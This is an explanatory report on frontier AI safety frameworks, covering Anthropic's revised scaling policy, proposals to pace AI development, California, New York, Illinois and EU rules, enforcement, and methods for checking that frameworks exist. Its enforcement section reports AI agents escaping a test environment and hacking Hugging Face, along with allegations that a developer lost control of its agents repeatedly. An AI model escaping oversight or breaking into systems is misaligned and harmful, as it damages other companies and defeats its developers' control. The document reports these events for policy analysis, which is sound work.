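Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with company plans and separate recommendations for the industry.

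| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic commitment | Not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | To carry out the company's own plans; stricter measures are recommendations for the industry |
| Role of competitors | Anthropic must keep its own risk acceptable whatever they do | Their models and safeguards can affect whether Anthropic goes ahead |
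| When it must delay | When its safeguards are not ready | In two situations that depend on competitors |
| If it is unclear whether a model has crossed | Anthropic needs a case that the model is far enough below | Anthropic decides whether the AI research threshold is met |
| Main public documents | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk reports every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals |

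Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: the ambiguous test results had weakened its public case that the risks were serious, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the old policy's requirements for more capable models alone. For example, RAND says its highest level of security, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

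Competition with less careful rivals was central to the argument. Anthropic thinks a developer that paused alone would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement.

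Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he argues that the company still broke promises people had relied on and made future coordination between companies and governments harder. He considers the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time. He also points out that the industry-wide recommendations are supposed to describe what it would take to keep everyone safe, so if Anthropic does less, the result is presumably not safe enough by its own account.

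Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and supported the change, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy was never as binding as it looked. Anthropic could always revise it, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He accepts that readers could easily have thought otherwise. The warning weakens the charge that Anthropic deceived people, but the change still harms coordination, because a rival that might have paused in the expectation that Anthropic would too now has less reason to do so.

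### Commitments that depend on competitors

Version 3.4 describes three situations in which competitors' behaviour affects what Anthropic must do. Two of them apply when it has a model that meets the AI research threshold:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
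- **Every competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong argument for safety, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

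None of these requires a delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic was worried about this situation, and it may also be the most likely one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether one of these situations applies, and must then use its judgement. Under these clauses, doubt about competitors can leave Anthropic with no duty to delay, whereas doubt about a model was a reason to add safeguards under version 2.

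### Marginal risk

Anthropic's new policy also formally includes arguments from marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. Suppose Larkmoor and one rival both sell unfiltered models that can help someone make a pathogen. If Larkmoor withdrew its model, attackers could use the rival's, so Larkmoor's marginal risk is close to zero. The same is true of the rival's. Each company could truthfully argue that its own model adds almost no risk, even though withdrawing both would remove all the risk the two models add together.

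The same problem arises with filters. If Larkmoor adds a filter that fails 5% of the time and its rival has none, attackers can still get help every time from the rival's model. If the rival then adds an equally good filter that fails independently, attackers who try both models get help only 9.75% of the time. Marginal risk is a reasonable measure of what one company can achieve alone, but a bad basis for deciding what all companies should do. It also ignores the possibility that rivals may respond to a release by releasing their own models sooner.

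Besides requiring extra approval, the policy has some disclosure rules to protect against abuse of the marginal-risk argument. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and uses marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Readers can then see when Anthropic is relying on its rivals' behaviour, but they can't check its estimate of how dangerous the rivals' models are.

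### A delay that the policy did not require

Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In November it used that freedom to postpone pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional people to safety work.

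The delay is evidence that Anthropic will still do some things that interfere with its business, even after dropping its promise to pause. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But the company will extend the delay only if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January, and outsiders can't tell in advance what would satisfy it.

Anthropic listed on the stock exchange on 19 November, and legal experts quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) said that commercial pressure could affect decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the seven directors, which gives it some power to resist that pressure. However, the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School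 said that founders and employees could combine to neutralise the trust in, for example, a dispute over whether to hold a model back for a couple of months of extra tests.

### The autumn 2026 proposals for shared limits

If competition makes it hard for one company to stop, an obvious remedy is for all of them to slow down together. Amodei called for this on 12 September 2026 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could catch up. A researcher, Jacob Coxon, had by then resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) adds that Amodei set out plans for coordination between companies and countries, and supported placing independent evaluators inside AI companies.

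OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Despite this support, Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November. The day before Anthropic's stock market listing, the Future of Life Institute published a statement condemning the company's pursuit of AI that can build itself. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while privately telling investors that such AI was the company's competitive advantage.

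In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on using AI to build more AI. Anthropic already waits 14 days before it lets any new model that advances the frontier help with research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. People could use that time to study the model before it helps build its successor.

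Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, so with the longer wait of 60 to 90 days, the next model might be developed entirely without the one held back. A fixed wait also avoids much of the difficulty with inconclusive tests, because it applies whether or not anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. But someone still has to decide which models advance the frontier and whether a task counts as safety work.

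Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had explained how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it. He also thought established companies would write the rules to keep out newcomers. A rule limited to the largest developers would spare most newcomers, but his first objection applies to any agency with the power to extend a delay. Such an agency would need published criteria and an appeals process.

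OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on the same day. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. To measure progress, they suggested an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, based on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text:

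$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of words or word fragments in the text, and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the one that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely continuations. Lower scores are better. Perplexity takes little computation and is a single number, so companies could compare it with an agreed limit much more easily than they could settle whether a model helps novices make weapons.

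Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. A company could then make its model much better at hacking or AI research without reaching the limit, because the model need not get much better at predicting text.

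## Finding out who must have a framework

A company's legal duty to have a safety framework comes from three US states and the European Union, whose rules differ in scope, content and timing. The limits on AI progress that Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in late 2026 have no legal force. The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

### Which companies the laws cover

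California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires only large frontier developers to have a framework. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It counts as large if its revenues were above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The computing total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so if Larkmoor uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the model's total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. Revenue includes that of affiliates, so if Larkmoor earns $480 million and its parent company earns another $30 million, Larkmoor is a large developer the following year.

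Under SB 53, smaller frontier developers must still publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause covers only large developers, so the law sets no fine for smaller ones that ignore these duties.

An outsider may struggle to tell who is covered, because companies often keep their computing totals secret and private companies rarely publish their revenue. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

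From 1 January 2027, Illinois will bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, which must publish a list of the companies that have filed. If Larkmoor is on the list, it accepts that it is covered. If it isn't, it may be exempt, or it may have failed to file, for which the agency can fine it $1,000 a day.

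The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of SB 53's. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, whatever the developer's revenue. A company selling a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations in both Europe and California would have duties under the EU's rules for the most capable models but none under SB 53.

### California: publish a framework and follow it

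SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its models internally. The developer must also describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company.

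However, the law only requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. It doesn't specify where a threshold should be or how well a safeguard must work. The developer has to explain its approach to using outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum for outside assessment.

The framework must address catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping control.

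The definition excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". This limits the marginal-risk argument. Larkmoor can point out that a recipe is in a public textbook, but it can't excuse its model's weapons advice by saying that a rival's chatbot gives the same advice.

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Larkmoor could therefore weaken its framework on 1 March, release a model under the new rules on 10 March, and publish those rules on 30 March. Until then, anyone comparing the release with the framework on Larkmoor's website would be using an outdated version.

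With each new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It sends separate summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't get these summaries through a records request. The developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, if it describes what kind of material it removed and why.

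### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature amended to resemble California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

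Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as using "the same core regulatory template". Of the three states, only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit. The law firm Cooley regards this requirement as part of a wider move from disclosure to verification (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

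Law firms have given different start dates for the Illinois duties. The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains the confusion, because it has several dates:

- **1 January 2027:** large developers must have a disclosure statement on file, giving their owners, addresses and contacts.
- **1 January 2028:** large developers must write, publish and follow a framework, and start hiring an auditor every year. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the audit duty applies.
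- **No separate date:** the sections on transparency reports for new models and on incident reports start when the Act as a whole takes effect.

A company could therefore be on Illinois's public list throughout 2027 without owing the state a framework. California's law would still require one.

### The European Union

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of systemic-risk models to test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. For models already on the market by then, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Act doesn't mention a safety framework. The duty to have one comes from the safety and security chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice. A company that doesn't sign the Code must show the European Commission that it complies with the Act in some other adequate way.

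Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office their framework and, before putting each model on the EU market, a report on that model. They must publish summaries of these documents only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The EU's regulator can therefore see more than California's, though the public may see less in the EU than in California.

The Code also covers a company's decisions in more detail. A signatory must define in advance the level of risk it will accept, include a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must cover four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must also normally involve independent outside evaluators, except in cases such as a model similar to one already shown to be safe.

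Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. None of the three states' framework laws gives the attorney general a comparable power to order a model's withdrawal.

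| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Broadly the same | The same | Code signatories with models above 10^25 operations |
| Where it goes | Company website | Company website | Company website | AI Office, with a public summary if needed |
| Routine outside check | None | None | Yearly independent audit | AI Office review, usually with outside evaluators |
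| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

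For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation but doesn't specify how to count violations, so a prosecutor might argue that one broken promise affecting four models is four violations.

### Who may audit

Illinois lets the developer choose and pay its own auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must be competent, which includes having experience employing or contracting with people who know frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards.

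Some of these rules are loose. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an audit firm could also earn millions consulting for the same developer. No one licenses the auditors, and the Act doesn't require developers to change auditors periodically. The reference to accepted standards doesn't help much yet, because there are no standardised outside audits of safety frameworks.

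The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted ones, though the developer can insist that the auditor read them on site or take no notes. The auditor's signed report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and describe any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including how much power the developer's senior safety staff have. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. The attorney general can ask for access, but under the Act the developer can redact that version too.

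Apart from SB 53, California has considered who should check AI companies. The 2025 version of SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that certified developers get some protection from lawsuits. That protection would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have had AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them. Executive Order N-9-26 also concerns auditors, but a governor's order directs state agencies and doesn't by itself oblige a private company to hire an auditor.

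### Why vague promises can pay

The laws can require a company to have a framework, to follow it, and to meet standards set by someone outside the company. The state laws concentrate on the first two. Their outside standards mostly concern paperwork, such as the list of topics and the reporting deadlines. The EU's rules go furthest in setting standards for the safety work itself.

A duty to follow your own framework has an awkward side effect. Suppose Larkmoor is choosing between two sentences. One promises not to release a model until its filter stops 99% of weapons requests. The other states that Larkmoor "may consider further safeguards as appropriate". Larkmoor thinks there is a 30% chance that commercial pressure will make it break the firm promise this year, and a 50% chance that the attorney general would then find out and win in court. With the maximum fine for one violation, the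 expected penalty is:

$$0.3 \times 0.5 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 = \$150{,}000$$

The expected penalty for the vague sentence is zero, because Larkmoor can't break it. Raising fines without setting a minimum standard could encourage companies to make weaker promises. If the maximum fine were $15 million, which is 3% of $500 million, the expected penalty would be $2.25 million for the firm promise and still zero for the vague one.

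Larkmoor might make the definite promise anyway, to reassure customers or because its own staff want a clear rule. Managers may also be less likely to break a promise once doing so becomes expensive. But the law gives lawyers a reason to suggest vaguer wording, and most published frameworks already contained vague wording before SB 53 took effect.

The most direct solution is a minimum standard that a company can't remove by editing its framework. The EU's Code partly provides one by requiring signatories to define acceptable risk and to stop if a model exceeds it. But each signatory still proposes its own criteria. If Larkmoor proposed very lax ones, the AI Office would have to challenge them, so the standard depends heavily on the office's expertise and willingness to act.

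California has some weaker remedies. SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to publish a "compliant document", so the attorney general could argue that a framework with no real thresholds doesn't cover the required topics. The duty to explain material changes makes it harder to weaken a promise quietly. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. If Larkmoor advertises that it never releases a dangerous model while its framework only promises to "consider" safeguards, the advertisements could break the law even though the framework doesn't. The company has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

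The Illinois audit doesn't solve the problem, because an auditor who checks compliance could truthfully report that Larkmoor did everything its vague framework required. The report might still embarrass Larkmoor, since its assessment of internal controls could show customers that nobody at the company has the power to stop a release.

### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. A watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore the law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026). The watchdog couldn't sue under SB 53 itself, because only the attorney general can sue for the law's penalty.

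The law's limits became clearer in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state didn't think the attack met SB 53's threshold for reporting. Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. Otherwise, a model must have deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. So an AI agent can break into another company's servers without its developer having to report it.

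Illinois copied this definition into its own law about two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Its shorter 72-hour deadline wouldn't have helped, because the deadline applies only to incidents that meet the definition.

OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it. The company wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, including conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the stricter SB 1047, thinks Governor Newsom was wrong to veto SB 1047 in 2024.

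California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53.

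Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, missed signs that they had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. He also alleges that OpenAI didn't follow its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

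Older, general laws have an advantage here because they don't depend on what OpenAI promised in its framework. An activity can be a public nuisance even if the company never promised to avoid it, so a vaguely worded framework is no defence. The claim that OpenAI misled the public does depend on what the company said, including what it said outside the framework.

The remedies also differ. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek only a fine when a developer breaks its framework. In this case, Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, as the Associated Press reports in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The fines he is seeking are smaller, at $2,500 per violation (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). If a court counted each of 80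 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $200,000, but it could instead count, for example, the number of people a misleading statement reached.

SB 53 might still matter to the case, because California's Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, which allows a plaintiff to base a claim on the breach of another statute. But the caption alone doesn't support describing the lawsuit as the first enforcement of SB 53.

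The disclosure laws may also face a challenge. xAI is challenging a different California law in court, one that requires AI companies to disclose information about their training data. A judge refused to suspend that law while the case continues, and the dispute is now before a federal appeals court. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that the case could still invalidate or weaken many kinds of transparency law. Safety frameworks contain different information from descriptions of training data, so a win for xAI wouldn't automatically end the duty to publish safety frameworks.

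### Who has to prove what

None of the three state laws makes a developer prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Larkmoor could publish a report showing that its model gives substantial help with weapons and release the model the same day, if its framework allowed this. If the attorney general believed that Larkmoor had broken its framework, the state would have to prove it. Illinois does require a developer to submit a filing to operate there, much like a licence, but the filing contains names and addresses rather than evidence of safety.

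The EU comes closer. A signatory has to justify its decision that a model's risks are acceptable and submit that reasoning before putting the model on the market. A company that wants a model above the computing threshold exempted from the systemic-risk rules must show that the model doesn't pose such risks, and the Commission can reject its argument. But unlike a drug company with a new medicine, the developer doesn't need approval before release. If the company's report doesn't persuade the AI Office, the office has to step in, perhaps after people have already started using the model.

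Most duties in the state laws require companies to produce information, which fits the argument that governments should adopt process rules early. Companies still decide whether to release a model.

SB 53 does place a burden of proof on developers in one situation, when a safety employee claims that the company punished them for reporting a danger. Once the employee shows that the report was probably a contributing factor, the company must prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. If a Larkmoor engineer loses her job after reporting that the sales team switched off the weapons filter, Larkmoor has to meet this demanding standard to justify firing her, though it did not have to meet any such standard to release the model.

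## Checking that a framework exists and is in force

A company that is required by law to publish a framework, or that promised to in Seoul, may not have done so. Looking at its website doesn't always settle the question. Among the same twenty Seoul signatories, Stelling and colleagues listed six that had published no framework, while Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, counted eight. The difference comes from two companies whose documents may or may not count as frameworks.

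An existence check is easier to repeat if the reviewer follows fixed steps and decides beforehand what evidence to accept.

| Step | Enough | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the company and the model | The legal entity and the exact model, from the framework, the terms of service or a filing | A brand name |
| 2. Find the document | The full text on the company's website, or a copy from a regulator | A press release about it |
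| 3. Confirm its date, version and approval | An effective date and version number in the text; minutes or a signed resolution for approval | A "last updated" date on a web page |
| 4. Confirm that it covers this model and internal use | A clear statement of scope, and a report on the model that names the framework version | A general promise about the company's models |
| 5. Confirm that it is still current | The company's version history on the day of the check, and written confirmation | A saved link or a search result |
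| 6. Archive it | A dated copy that someone outside the company holds | A bookmark |
| 7. Check that the people, channels and safeguards are there | Interviews, internal records and live tests | The company's description of them |

Anyone can do most of the first six steps from public sources. The seventh usually needs the company's cooperation.

### Finding the right document

One brand can cover several legal entities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's Code of Practice. Someone checking a model on sale in Germany should therefore start with the Irish company.

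In California the document is OpenAI's framework, but in the EU it is only the public summary of a separate one. To confirm that the EU framework exists, a reviewer would need a copy from OpenAI or a statement from the AI Office that it has received one.

Anthropic has two documents, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* and the *Frontier Compliance Framework*. It describes the first as its voluntary safety policy and the second as its compliance framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements. It published the *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's website still listed both documents in July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

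The two documents use different definitions. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and leaves legal definitions to its compliance documents. SB 53's definition also covers much smaller disasters. A reviewer should start with the compliance framework to check whether Anthropic has broken its legal duty to follow its framework, and with the *Responsible Scaling Policy* to check whether it has kept its voluntary promises. Stelling and colleagues scored the *Responsible Scaling Policy* because it was more comprehensive, so their score doesn't measure the compliance framework.

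The newer of OpenAI's two frameworks refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how the company decides on deployment. OpenAI began rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, so a reviewer has to check that the appendix still exists and describes the same process.

### Versions, dates and approval

Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Its website gives the effective date of each version and, for several of them, a marked-up comparison with the previous version. METR's index, *Published company policies*, provides an independent check. In November it listed version 3.4 first, followed by eight earlier versions.

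Even a two-day gap between a framework revision taking effect and a system card's publication can matter. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, its report on the model's tests and safeguards, on 28 May 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a website that archives and analyses company policies, Anthropic evaluated the model under version 3.3. That version took effect on 26 May and revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Some of the testing probably took place earlier, so a reviewer should ask which wording the testers used. The marked-up comparison shows how the threshold changed, but only internal records could answer that question.

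Old copies can also cause mistakes. A June copy of Anthropic's policy page would list version 3.3 as current, but version 3.4 replaced it in July. Even the live page can be out of date. OpenAI, for example, allows itself 30 days to publish a material change to its governance framework. It is worth asking the company to confirm in writing which version applies.

Approval is harder to check from outside. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the governance framework, and the company presents material changes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the Irish company's board "for oversight". The text doesn't require either board to vote. A reviewer needs the minutes to tell whether the directors approved a change or only heard about it.

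### A draft that lost its thresholds

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025. In its March 2025 comparison, METR included the draft among the twelve published frameworks and labelled it as a draft. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July and the final framework in August. According to Stelling and colleagues, the draft contained specific capability thresholds and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking, but the final version left the thresholds out.

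When Grok 4 came out, xAI had a draft framework but apparently none in force. The draft described benchmarks that "could be used" to measure the company's models. A reviewer therefore couldn't call the release a breach, but shouldn't count the draft as a working framework either. Drafts are worth archiving because the final text alone wouldn't show that xAI had ever proposed stricter terms.

METR's December 2025 comparison still listed xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, quoting a passage in which xAI describes quantitative thresholds that it "may utilize". METR and Stelling's group could both be right if the remaining thresholds measure something other than capability, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests. A reviewer therefore has to check what each threshold measures.

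### Does it cover internal use?

OpenAI's governance framework applies to covered models that the company has released and "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the risk is that a model might get around oversight. An outsider can't tell from this whether the framework covers a particular model that only OpenAI's staff use. The company's list of covered models or a risk assessment of that model that cites the framework would settle the question. California officials are better placed than the public to check because they receive confidential summaries of risks from internal use.

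### People, channels and safeguards

A framework might name a safety officer who left months ago, or describe a filter that nobody has switched on. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that users, investors and governments need reliable ways to find out whether promised safeguards exist. They want independent auditors to see internal records and interview staff, because they don't think publication is enough when many of the details are confidential and take expertise to interpret.

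An interview can establish whether the person named in a framework still has the job, receives the test results and knows what decisions the framework assigns to them. Most frameworks name no such person. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in detail, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned a similar role.

**Whistleblowing channels.** In a questionnaire for AI companies, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked whether each company's whistleblowing policy was public, private or non-existent. It requested a link to any public policy and a reason for keeping a private one secret. Readers can check a linked policy, but they have to take the company's word that a private one exists. In February 2026, Anthropic gave staff an updated policy for reporting breaches of its framework, and it posted the update publicly in March. A company can also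 have a policy on its website that staff have never heard of. A reviewer can check for this by interviewing employees whom the company didn't choose and arranging for one of them to send a test message. California law requires developers to have internal channels for whistleblowers, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

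To check that a safety filter is in force, the reviewer can send a request through each customer route that the filter should block but whose answer would be harmless. A refusal doesn't prove the filter is there, because the model may have been trained to refuse such requests itself. The reviewer also needs the log entry showing that the filter acted, and even then the test shows only that the filter is connected.

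Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. The reviewer should therefore record the date, the model version and the routes tested, and repeat the test when the version or the routes change.

### Twelve frameworks, and six or eight missing

The twenty Seoul signatories, plus two large Chinese developers that didn't sign, stood as follows at the end of 2025:

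| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published a related document | IBM, Samsung |
| Signed but published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| Neither signed nor published | Alibaba, DeepSeek |

IBM and Samsung account for the difference between six and eight. In March 2025, METR described their publications as "similar documents" to the twelve frameworks. But METR's later list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes IBM as having summarised its existing practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung as having published a framework for on-device AI. METR put neither company among the twelve or the six.

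The signatories had promised "a safety framework focused on severe risks", according to the text archived by AGORA. As METR describes it, IBM's document doesn't meet that commitment. Samsung's is a framework, but its rules are for AI that runs on phones and other devices, so they wouldn't cover a larger model in a data centre. So eight is the better count of missing frameworks for frontier models.

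A reviewer who applies the test strictly to IBM should apply it as strictly to the twelve. Cohere's framework concentrates on risks to its business customers, such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. The company explicitly excludes nuclear and radiological risks and self-replicating AI, on the grounds that research on them is immature. Its document is clearly a framework, but it is debatable whether it focuses on severe risks.

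The total was still twelve companies when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. In its review of the new version, GovAI counted eleven other companies with similar frameworks. By the end of May, the number of documents had grown to at least fourteen, including separate legal frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies without a framework could publish one at any time, so a reviewer should search their websites again before repeating the count.

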